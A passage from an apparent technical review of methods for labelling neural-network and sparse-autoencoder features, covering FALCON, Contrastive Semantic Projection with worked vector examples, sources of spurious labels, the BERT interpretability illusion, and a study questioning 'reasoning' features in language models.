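4. Find comparison images on which the feature is below its mean but the network's other features closely match their average on the activating images.
5. Extract words from the comparison images too, and delete those words from the list.

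One feature activated on komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The comparison images also yielded "white" and "dog", so FALCON deleted those two and kept the other four.

In a study of 115 features, crowdworkers were asked which description fitted the activating images but not the comparison images. They chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. Unlike the other two methods, FALCON had already used those comparison images to delete words. The result shows that FALCON's words separate the two sets, but not that they describe the feature.

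Kalibhat and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of features met their criterion for being explainable, which was having more than ten strongly activating images. That share is weak evidence of how good the features' labels are. Across networks, it ranged from 0.68% for an image classifier to 25.63% for BYOL, a network trained without labels. Some features that passed still had no visible theme, such as one that fired on both mushrooms and water towers, so the researchers turned to groups of features. For example, one feature fired on rockets and morels, and another on fly agaric mushrooms and underwater plants, but the images that strongly activated both showed only morels.

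Bouanani and colleagues object that deleting whole words is brittle, because a concept can be partly relevant. "Dog" correctly describes a komondor, and deleting it leaves the breed name as the only word for the animal on the list. The threshold of 0.08 adds to the problem. If captions match images with a similarity of about 0.3, a word passes the threshold once it appears for slightly more than a quarter of the images. Assuming the same threshold applies to the comparison images, "carton" would stay on the list if it appeared for 25% of them but be deleted if it appeared for 30%.

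### Removing part of a vector

Bouanani and colleagues replaced deletion with a subtraction of adjustable strength. They extended SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP embeddings of a feature's top-activating images and picks the label whose embedding has the largest inner product with that average. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), first pairs each activating image with its nearest neighbour among images with below-average activation.

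Let $p$ be the embedding of the activating image and $n$ that of its neighbour, both scaled to length 1. Their inner product $p \cdot n$ is then their cosine similarity. Any such $p$ splits into a part along $n$, which is $(p \cdot n)\,n$, and a remainder perpendicular to it. CSP removes a share $g$ of the part along $n$:

$$v = p - g\,(p \cdot n)\,n = (1-g)(p \cdot n)\,n + \bigl[\,p - (p \cdot n)\,n\,\bigr].$$

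With $g = 0$ nothing changes, and with $g = 1$ nothing along $n$ is left. CSP then adds up the results for all $K$ pairs, weighting each by the activation $a(x_k)$ of its activating image, and scores a label with embedding $t$ by

$$s(t) = \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a(x_k)\,v_k\Bigr) \cdot t.$$

CSP chooses the label with the highest score. VisDiff also tested subtracting embeddings, with poor results, but in that test a model had to put the difference into words, whereas CSP only has to rank existing labels.

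In an invented two-dimensional example, "carton" has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and "cat" has $(0, 1)$. A photograph of a cat in a carton, with the cat more prominent, is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its neighbour, a photograph of a cat somewhere else, is $n = (0, 1)$. Then $p \cdot n = 0.8$ and $v = (0.6,\; 0.8(1-g))$. The last column gives the score of a third label, "cat in a carton", whose embedding is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

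| $g$ | $v$ | "cat" | "carton" | "cat in a carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

"Carton" ranks above "cat" once $g$ exceeds 0.25. If the candidates also include "cat in a carton", "carton" ranks first only when $g$ exceeds 0.625.

The second threshold, $g$, is a problem because two different features can have the same $p$ and $n$. For example, a feature that responds to cartons and one that responds only to cats in cartons could have the same activating image and the same neighbour. CSP would then give both features the same label, and $g$ would determine which one was labelled correctly.

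Real neighbours contain other things too. Suppose the neighbour shows a cat on a sofa, and the sofa is a third dimension, so $n = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The similarity between them falls to 0.64, so each unit of $g$ removes less of the cat, and "carton" scores higher than "cat" only when $g$ exceeds 0.39. The subtraction also gives "sofa" a negative score, which does no harm here.

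Concepts also overlap in a real embedding space. Write $p = \alpha c + \beta f$, where $c$ is the feature's concept and $f$ is the accompanying one, both of length 1, and let $n = f$. Substituting gives

$$v = \alpha c + (1-g)\,\beta f - g\,\alpha\,(c \cdot f)\,f.$$

(The paper omits the $\alpha$ in the last term, apparently by mistake.) The middle term is the unwanted content, which shrinks as $g$ grows. The last term is the loss from also removing whatever part of $c$ lies along $f$. With full subtraction, the correct label's score is $\alpha\,(1 - (c \cdot f)^2)$. This stays close to $\alpha$ when the two concepts are nearly unrelated, like cartons and cats, but falls to 19% of $\alpha$ at an overlap of 0.9.

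### Results on ordinary photographs

Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three other labeling methods. SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect use the highest-activating images, while Linear Explanations fits a linear model over the whole range of activations. They tested four sets of 200 features, two of channels from the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and two of features from SAEs trained on CLIP. One SAE used a standard sparsity penalty, and the other kept only the 64 largest activations (top-k). All methods used the same list of candidate labels, which were class names from ImageNet-21k, a large image collection. CSP and SemanticLens used each feature's top 30 images.

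They scored the chosen labels in three ways:

- The mean activation on images that a diffusion model generates from the label, as a percentage of the feature's highest activation on real images.
- The AUROC for telling those generated images from 500 random photographs by the feature's activation.
- The correlation with SigLIP's scores on held-out photographs, as in their prompting experiment.

The first four columns of numbers below give the activation on generated images for each set. The last two are averages over all four sets.

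| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | SAE, top-k | SAE, standard | AUROC | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.3 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 29.0 | 0.81 | 23.3 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 36.2 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 33.4 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Linear Explanations | 34.6 | 31.0 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 0.87 | 27.6 |
| CSP, $g = 0.5$ | 37.4 | 31.2 | 57.3 | 32.3 | 0.85 | 24.4 |
| CSP, $g = 1$ | 37.1 | 34.4 | 57.2 | 34.7 | 0.87 | 24.2 |

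With full subtraction, CSP beat all three alternatives on generated images in every set. Across this experiment and two more in which vision-language models supplied extra candidates, its average relative gains were 14.0% over SemanticLens (about 5.3 percentage points), 10.6% over Linear Explanations (about 4.2 points) and 6.0% over CLIP-Dissect (about 2.4 points). Several gaps in the table are smaller than the standard errors of about two points, but each advantage was significant in tests that compared the methods feature by feature and pooled all four sets.

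Linear Explanations stayed clearly ahead on correlation. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to its training, which resembles the way the correlation is computed. That is probably part of the reason, but the two measures also test different things. Activation on generated images mostly tests precision, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow, such as "cat in a carton" for a feature that responds to all cartons. The correlation also covers photographs that the label misses, so poor recall lowers it too. CSP's results are therefore good evidence that subtraction removes wrong or overly broad labels, but weaker evidence that the labels it picks cover everything the feature responds to.

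In the best example, nearly all of a feature's top images show spiders. The other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but images generated from those labels activated it only weakly. One of the feature's five strongest images showed a web with no spider, and the comparison images contained spiders and insects but no webs. CSP chose "spider web", and images generated from that label activated the feature strongly. But CSP can be too specific. When the list of candidate labels included extra ones written from activating images only, CSP labelled a feature for wooded scenery "cedar of Lebanon", and images generated from that label activated the feature less than images from other labels did.

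Two simpler forms of subtraction improved scores much less than CSP did. One, a graded version of FALCON, lowered each label's score by its similarity to the comparison images. The other subtracted the average embedding of the comparison images from that of the activating images. On ResNet-50 they scored 29.6 and 28.4 on generated images, compared with 28.2 for SemanticLens and 34.4 for CSP. On the top-k SAE they scored 53.4 and 52.4, compared with 50.4 for SemanticLens and 57.2 for CSP. A likely reason is that plain subtraction removes the whole comparison vector, including content that the activating images never had, whereas CSP scales the amount it removes to the similarity of each pair.

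These variants apparently lack CSP's activation weighting as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. Results for different values of $g$ suggest that the weighting matters little on ResNet-50. At $g = 0.1$, with the weighting on and hardly any subtraction, CSP scored only 0.4 points above SemanticLens. On the top-k SAE, the same difference was 2.3 points, so weighting could account for up to a third of the gain there.

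Weighting probably makes CSP more tolerant of weak examples. When the number of images per feature rose from 30 to 100, SemanticLens's score on ResNet-50 fell by 14% and CSP's fell by 4%.

These features had the highest average activations in their set. Most SAE features activate far less often, and a rare feature may not have 30 good activating images to average.

### When subtraction removes too much

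Bouanani and colleagues call the main failure *over-projection*. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and the methods that use only activating images labelled it correctly. The feature's comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $g = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

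An invented example shows how a correct label can lose this way. Let the three dimensions stand for "animal", "specific to elephants" and "plant".

| Vector | Coordinates | Score at $g = 0.5$ | Score at $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating image, $p$ | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | | |
| Comparison image, $n$ | (1, 0, 0) | | |
| Label "elephant" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Label "elephant tree" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

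The embedding of "elephant" consists mostly of "animal", which CSP has removed from the feature's vector but not from the label. "Elephant tree" has no "animal" component, so it ranks above "elephant" once $g$ exceeds about 0.81, even though the feature has nothing to do with plants.

Over-projection becomes more likely as the two sets grow more alike. For vectors of length 1, the length of $v$ is

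$$\|v\| = \sqrt{1 - g(2-g)\,(p \cdot n)^2}.$$

At a cosine similarity of 0.96, full subtraction leaves a vector of length 0.28, and half subtraction leaves 0.56. For a single pair, the shorter length alone does no harm because it scales every label's score equally, but unrelated differences between the two photographs, such as lighting or scale, can affect which label is chosen. If these differences account for a length of 0.2 at right angles to the feature's concept after full subtraction, the concept has only about 0.2 left, and the two carry equal weight in choosing the label. Averaging over many pairs cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur.

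Half subtraction leaves 0.48 of shared content and the same 0.28 of distinct content, which lowers the ratio of shared to distinct from 3.4 to 1.7. A correct label that describes both the general kind of object and its distinguishing detail can still rank first.

### Skin lesions

Bouanani and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.96 in their medical study. They took 64 features from an SAE trained on WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, and used 16 activating and 16 comparison images for each. The images came from ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs of benign and malignant lesions. The researchers had no suitable image generator, so they scored labels only by correlation, using the dermatology model DermLIP in place of SigLIP. The columns show the three lists of candidates: the collection's eight diagnoses alone, the diagnoses plus labels GPT-5.2 wrote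 from activating images, and the diagnoses plus labels it wrote from both sets.

| Method | Diagnoses only | With labels from activating images | With labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, $g = 0.5$ | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| CSP, $g = 1$ | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

CSP with half subtraction has the best score in the table, but its lead of 2.4 points is about one standard error, so it is tentative. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels without comparison images, leads in the other two columns. Full subtraction did worse than half subtraction in every column, as expected from the arithmetic. Part of the 0.96 similarity may come from what all close-ups of skin have in common.

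No amount of subtraction the researchers tried improved on SemanticLens when the eight diagnoses were the only candidate labels. A feature may respond to hair or nail colour, and if no diagnosis describes it, removing shared content can't produce a better label. The method's best single result came from a better list of candidates. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The comparison images were the same kind of close-up, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologist assessed the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that specialists would need to judge their usefulness.

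### Choosing how much to subtract

The best value of $g$ differed between experiments. On ResNet-50, the score on generated images rose at every step from 28.2 at $g = 0$ to 34.4 at $g = 1$. On the top-k SAE, the score peaked at $g = 0.9$. For skin lesions, the best values of $g$ were 0.4 with labels from activating images and 0.5 with labels from both sets. Bouanani and colleagues call choosing $g$ an open problem and suggest calibrating it on held-out data.

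Calibration would probably catch the worst over-projection. If pictures of elephant trees don't activate a feature, a smaller $g$ will score better on a held-out test that includes some. Calibration won't distinguish "carton" from "cat in a carton" unless the held-out images include empty cartons. A researcher would also need fresh images for the final evaluation, since the calibrated $g$ will look better than it is on the images used to choose it.

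A single value of $g$ may not suit every feature, even within one network. The spider-web and elephant features come from the same SAE, but full subtraction corrected one label and made the other worse. Recomputing the scores for a new $g$ takes little compute because the embeddings stay the same, so it may be better to run CSP at several values and treat each top-ranked label as a candidate to test on the network itself.

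### What the embedding model can represent

CSP uses one embedding model to find the comparison images, measure what they share with the activating ones, and match the result to a label. If the model doesn't encode what the feature responds to, all three steps fail. For example, MILAN described one neuron as responding to "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", but the embedding of a whole photograph may contain very little about such boundaries. The activating image and its neighbour would then differ mainly in other ways, and CSP would choose a label based on those differences. CSP always returns the highest-scoring label on its list, even if none fits.

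Small objects raise a related difficulty. CSP as described embeds whole images, so a carton in the corner of a crowded room will contribute little to $p$. MILAN masks its images and FALCON crops them, so both concentrate on the region where the feature is active. Cropping the activating image would help CSP, but it isn't obvious how to crop a neighbour in which the feature is inactive everywhere.

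The comparison images may also be poor. Bouanani and colleagues note that a small or specialised collection may lack a similar image that does not activate the feature, and Meissen and colleagues raised the same doubt about real images in general. CSP is partly protected against unrelated neighbours because it subtracts in proportion to $p \cdot n$. At a similarity of 0.3, full subtraction still leaves a vector of length 0.95, so the result stays close to that of SemanticLens. But if a neighbour is similar because it contains the feature's concept too weakly to activate the feature much, the subtraction removes the concept that the label should name.

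Bouanani and colleagues tested only images, though they suggest the approach could extend to text. But a text embedding usually summarises a whole passage, while a feature may respond to a single token. Changing "don't stop" to "please stop" in a long paragraph may switch the feature off but barely change the embedding. The subtraction would then find the right label only if nearly all of the small remainder came from that one word.

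## How a comparison produces a wrong hypothesis

A property can separate the activating inputs from the silent ones without being what the feature responds to. Such a property is a *spurious distinction*, and it can arise in at least five ways. Collecting more inputs from the same source reliably helps with only one of them. (Over-projection, where subtraction removes part of the correct concept, is a separate problem.)

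| Source of the error | Example | Do more inputs from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Another property accompanies the real trigger | Most texts containing "wait" are worked solutions | Only if some inputs have one property without the other |
| The two sets come from different places or had different treatment | One set has finished answers, the other unfinished ones | No |
| Chance in a small sample | Four of five activating texts happen to mention a number | Yes |
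| The explainer favours familiar themes | It names the objects in a picture, but the feature responds to their layout | Rarely |
| The feature has several triggers | One label has to cover quantities, opinions and articles | No |

### A property that accompanies the trigger

Suppose a feature activates on the word "wait" in a corpus where that word mostly appears in worked solutions to maths problems ("wait, that can't be right"). If 95% of the activating texts and 2% of the non-activating ones are worked solutions, the label "worked solution" has $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$. Its classification accuracy, $(1+r-f)/2$, is 0.965.

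The wrong label can even rank above the right one. If the real trigger were subtler, such as a change of mind, the verifier might detect it in only 85% of the activating texts and wrongly detect it in 5% of the others. The correct label would then score 0.90. More texts from the same corpus would make both estimates more precise, but "worked solution" would still rank first. The researcher needs texts that have one property without the other, such as a worked solution in which nobody changes their mind.

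Sometimes it isn't clear that two properties that occur together can be separated. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three features that it associates with reasoning in a language model. The model then used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the expected box. The paper concludes that the features encode both reasoning and the structure of formal output. But suppressing them would have the same effect if they were only formatting features that are active while the model reasons.

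### Sets collected in different ways

A difference in how researchers collect the two sets can produce a distinction unrelated to the feature. Suppose a researcher centres every activating excerpt on its most active token but takes the comparison excerpts from the beginnings of documents. Most of the activating excerpts will start mid-sentence, so the hypothesis "sentence fragments" will separate the sets for almost any feature.

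Researchers also run the comparison in the opposite direction. They start with a concept, gather texts with and without it, and look for features that are more active on the texts that contain it. The shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system found in well-known datasets would mislead this search too.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) measured the problem on high-reward and low-reward completions, which were used as proxies for good and bad reasoning. A classifier given only short word sequences, without the model's activations, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out completions. Removing digits and answer formatting barely changed this. Three structural properties (length, whether the reasoning section has an end, and whether a boxed answer appears) reached 0.70 alone. Much of the apparent difference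 in reasoning was therefore a difference in whether the model had finished its solution. Finished solutions may also contain better reasoning, but comparing these two sets can't show whether a feature responds to the reasoning or to the solution being finished.

Features found on one dataset may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for linear classifiers trained on the model's activations. Other datasets had good features for answerability, but they weren't the ones found on SQuAD. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not elsewhere, which suggests that the extra features reflected specifics of SQuAD more than answerability.

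### Chance patterns in small samples

Suppose the explainer sees five activating and five silent texts, as in the 2022 system, and that some property unrelated to the feature is true of half of all texts. The property fits all five activating texts with probability 1/32 and none of the silent ones with probability 1/32. It therefore separates the two groups perfectly with probability

$$\frac{1}{32} \times \frac{1}{32} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

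This is unlikely for any one property, but an explainer has a great many to choose from: whether the text mentions a number, is in the past tense, sounds cheerful, and so on. Of 1,000 such properties, about one will separate the groups perfectly by luck. (The properties don't have to be independent for this average to hold.)

An explainer may also accept imperfect separation. If it accepts any property that fits at least four of the five activating texts and at most one of the silent ones, each property has a probability of $(6/32)^2 \approx 0.035$ of qualifying, so about 35 of the 1,000 properties will qualify. This number falls quickly as the groups get larger.

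| Texts per group | Chance that a property fits at least 80% of one group and at most 20% of the other | Expected number among 1,000 properties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.000035 | 0.03 |

A property can separate two groups of texts by chance, especially if it is common. If a share $p$ of all texts have the property, the probability that all $n$ texts in the first group have it and none of the $n$ in the second do is $[p(1-p)]^n$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. With five texts per group and $p = 0.1$, it is only about six in a million. Coincidences therefore tend to produce vague labels about tone, tense or length. A specific label such as "spider web" is unlikely to arise by chance, though it could still describe something that merely accompanies what activates the feature.

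### The explainer's preference for familiar themes

When several labels fit the examples equally well, the explainer's biases determine which one it writes. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists weaknesses of language models that could affect their labels for image features. The models have trouble with spatial relations, counting and structure, and they sometimes mention objects that aren't there. For example, a feature that responds to objects on the left of a picture might get a label for whichever objects appear there most often. The wording of the prompt can also restrict the labels.

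The paper replaces language models with a vision-based pipeline that represents each feature by the average word embedding of the names of the objects that activate it. This removes the effect of the prompt but introduces a stronger bias towards objects, since the pipeline can only describe a feature for layout or texture in terms of objects.

A comparison set that shares the familiar theme can rule that theme out as the explanation. But if the explainer can't perceive or express the real difference, it will probably choose the most familiar of the remaining differences.

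### Several triggers in one label

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises methods that give every feature a single description. Its example is a feature in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, for which it gives separate descriptions covering quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM generates several descriptions for each feature and measures how similar they are. Low similarity indicates that the feature has unrelated triggers.

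Using one label for a feature with several unrelated triggers favours a broad label. Suppose a feature has three such triggers, each responsible for a third of its activating texts. A label that describes one trigger perfectly fits a third of the activating texts and almost no silent ones ($r = 1/3$, $f \approx 0$), so its classification accuracy is 0.67. A vague label that fits every activating text scores $1 - f/2$, which is higher whenever $f$ is below two thirds. "Informal prose" could therefore score higher even if it fit half of all silent texts.

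Choosing better silent inputs cannot fix this, because no short label is correct. Hard negatives could rule out "informal prose", but the explainer would then have to use a label that misses two thirds of the activating texts.

### One BERT neuron with several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early warning about such errors. The researchers studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers that its final layer computes to represent a sentence as a neuron, and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. The sentences came from four collections, which held about 625,000 in all.

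Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they were historical statements that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out or handing over objects. Anyone who used only one of these collections would probably have been satisfied with a label based on it.

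To see how common this was, the researchers showed sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators, without telling them which sets were top-activating and which were random. The table gives the share of sets in which the two annotators did or didn't find a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
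| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets, as expected from the chance calculation. Annotators also differed widely, finding from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. But chance and imagination can't explain the 80%, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

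Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's embedding space, so many of the top ten sentences for any direction, even a random one, come from the cluster furthest along it. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. In support, they report that the top sentences in patterned sets were closer to being one another's nearest neighbours than those in unpatterned sets, although the difference was clear on only two of the four collections.

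A comparison set from the same collection wouldn't have exposed the error, because song meanings do separate the top sentences for neuron 221 from other Quora questions. A threshold on activation might have helped more. For 62% of the pairs of collections, all of the top ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so some of the labels may describe sentences that barely activated the neuron.

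Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested in each collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. This pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but less than a tenth of the pairs with the pattern in any one collection.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a varied corpus can avoid the illusion. It takes its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text from many sources, and each neuron's top examples come from at least two of those sources. It also studies only neurons that predict a particular next word, whose behaviour should depend less on the source. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if it activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

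Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to produce features with fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, but good scores for their labels don't show that they do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The labels may be correct, because a random network can still respond differently to different words, but the scores don't show that the network learned the concept in the label.

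### The search for "reasoning" features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of looking for the features behind a language model's ability to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare text that contains such steps with text that doesn't, and treat the features whose activation differs most as reasoning features. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary and style, so a feature for the word "wait" could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

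Ma and colleagues reproduced the search on six open-weight models. Their reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard maths problems with written solutions, and from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The comparison texts came from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and used each feature's highest activation on a text as its activation on the whole. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations in units of their pooled standard deviation:

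$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

The top 100 features in each case became the candidates. In the main experiments their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 texts on each side, an unrelated feature would usually have a $d$ within about 0.05 of zero, and the largest of 16,384 such values would be about 0.2.

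But the candidates were not very selective. In one case with an average $d$ of 0.83, the average AUROC was 0.67, so a random reasoning text activated a candidate more strongly than a random Pile text did only about two times in three.

The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. Fourteen make up the main experiments, and the other eight repeat the work on three more models or with a different ranking method.

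### Inserting a few tokens

If a candidate represents reasoning, adding a few words to unrelated text shouldn't activate it. Ma and colleagues tested this in three steps.

1. Find the single tokens, pairs and triples on which the feature is most active in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into 500 texts from the Pile. The eight versions of this step include putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing existing words, and inserting pairs or triples.
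3. Compare the activations with those on 500 unaltered Pile texts, and keep the version with the largest effect.

A $d$ of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, and one between 0.2 and 0.5 as a weak effect. Features with a $d$ below 0.2 were labeled *context-dependent* and went on to the next test.

| Model | Configurations | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with any effect | Average $d$ from insertion |
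|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% | 0.54–1.27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% | 0.76–1.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% | 0.52–0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% | 0.61–0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% | 0.21–0.28 |

The paper's headline figure is that inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, shown in the first three rows. This figure includes weak effects, which fall far short of switching a feature on. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%. Almost no candidate on the two Gemma 2 models showed a large effect, so sensitivity to single words varies greatly between models and their SAEs. In two further configurations, which ranked the features of Gemma 3 4B in other ways, 95% and 96% of the candidates showed some effect.

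For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues also report that inserting the tokens into Pile text raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 on reasoning text. They describe this as parity, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The tokens seem to account for the strongest activations better than for typical ones.

If inserting words such as "wait" into text that contains no reasoning makes a feature much more active, the feature doesn't activate only on reasoning. It may still respond to other things besides those words. For example, a feature that responds both to the word "wait" and to a real change of mind would also become more active when a researcher inserts "wait".

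### Counterexamples written by a model

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent candidates, up to 20 per configuration, with counterexamples from the language model Gemini 3 Pro.

1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning texts, and proposes what pattern the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that have the pattern but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if its activation exceeds half the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts.
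3. It also rewrites five strongly activating reasoning texts in other words. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation falls below 5% of that highest value.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early once there are three of each.
5. Gemini looks at all the results and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

In the main experiments, none of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Another 126 features from the other configurations failed.

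Some of the rejections are convincing. One feature of Gemma 3 4B activated on the "I" in "First, I need to", and it activated just as strongly when the rest of the sentence was about wiping a table. It barely activated on a paraphrase containing the calculation that seven marbles plus two make nine.

Other examples depend on what counts as reasoning. For one feature, the supposedly non-reasoning texts include someone looking for drilled holes to work out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. This is everyday reasoning, and a feature for practical planning ought to activate on it. Some paraphrases also leave out the reasoning steps. A passage that planned an answer about the ethics of AI became a single statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. A genuine reasoning feature could reasonably not activate on that statement.

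The procedure is also strict, because it tests whether counterexamples exist, not how common they are. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of the texts Gemini wrote, Gemini would still find at least three false positives in 50 attempts 89% of the time. But in practice, 75% of the 153 features with published figures took only one or two rounds, or at most ten attempts of each kind. Those features must have been wrong much more than 10% of the time on texts designed to fool them. Ma and colleagues report no control test on features whose meaning is already well established, which would show how often the procedure rejects a correct label.

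Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidates in Gemma 3 12B while the model answered questions. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest figure is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. They say that such interventions are not a reliable way to tell whether a feature encodes reasoning.

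### Why sparse coding might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues propose a reason why an SAE would learn a feature for "wait" more readily than one for reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The varied part is random and spread evenly over $m$ other directions, all at right angles to one another, with an average squared length of 1. A sparse code $z$ then minimises

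$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the cue direction and the $m$ others. The dictionary therefore contains everything needed to reconstruct $h$ perfectly, and any loss comes from the penalty $\lambda$.

Because the directions are at right angles, the best code shrinks each coordinate separately, moving it towards zero by $\lambda/2$ or setting it to exactly zero if its size was less than that. The cue has a single coordinate of size $a$, which becomes $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has $m$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so when $m is large enough to put that size well below $\lambda/2$, nearly all of them become zero.

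The theorem puts a limit on the share of the varied part's squared length that survives. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{m}/(2b)$, the share is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}.$$

At $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the threshold $\lambda/2$ is $0.25b$. The table also gives the exact share, which follows from an expression in the proof, and the share of the cue that remains if $a = b$.

| Directions, $m$ | Typical coordinate | Limit on the varied share retained | Exact varied share | Cue share |
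|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25b$ | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 64 | $0.125b$ | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.56 |
| 144 | $0.083b$ | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.56 |

The cue and the varied part start with the same average squared length, but with 144 directions the code keeps more than half of the cue and almost none of the varied part. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

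The result depends heavily on the assumption that every piece of reasoning uses all $m$ directions a little. SAEs assume the opposite, that each input uses a few directions strongly. Suppose each piece of reasoning used only four of the 144 directions, with a coordinate of $0.5b$ in each. The penalty would reduce each coordinate to $0.25b$, and a quarter of the squared length would remain instead of 0.04%. The theorem doesn't show that reasoning is in fact spread thinly over the dictionary. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and say its purpose is to motivate the experiments.

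### How much the result rules out

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must stay inactive on text that contains phrases typical of reasoning but no reasoning. It must also stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic. They call this definition intentionally strict.

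The last two conditions are reasonable for any label meant to describe meaning. The first is a problem because "reasoning" is so broad. A feature that responded to borrowing in subtraction, in any wording, would represent a real step of reasoning but would not activate on most reasoning texts. It would fail the first condition, and it might never rank high enough to become a candidate. A network may therefore have many features for particular kinds of reasoning even if the search finds no general reasoning feature.

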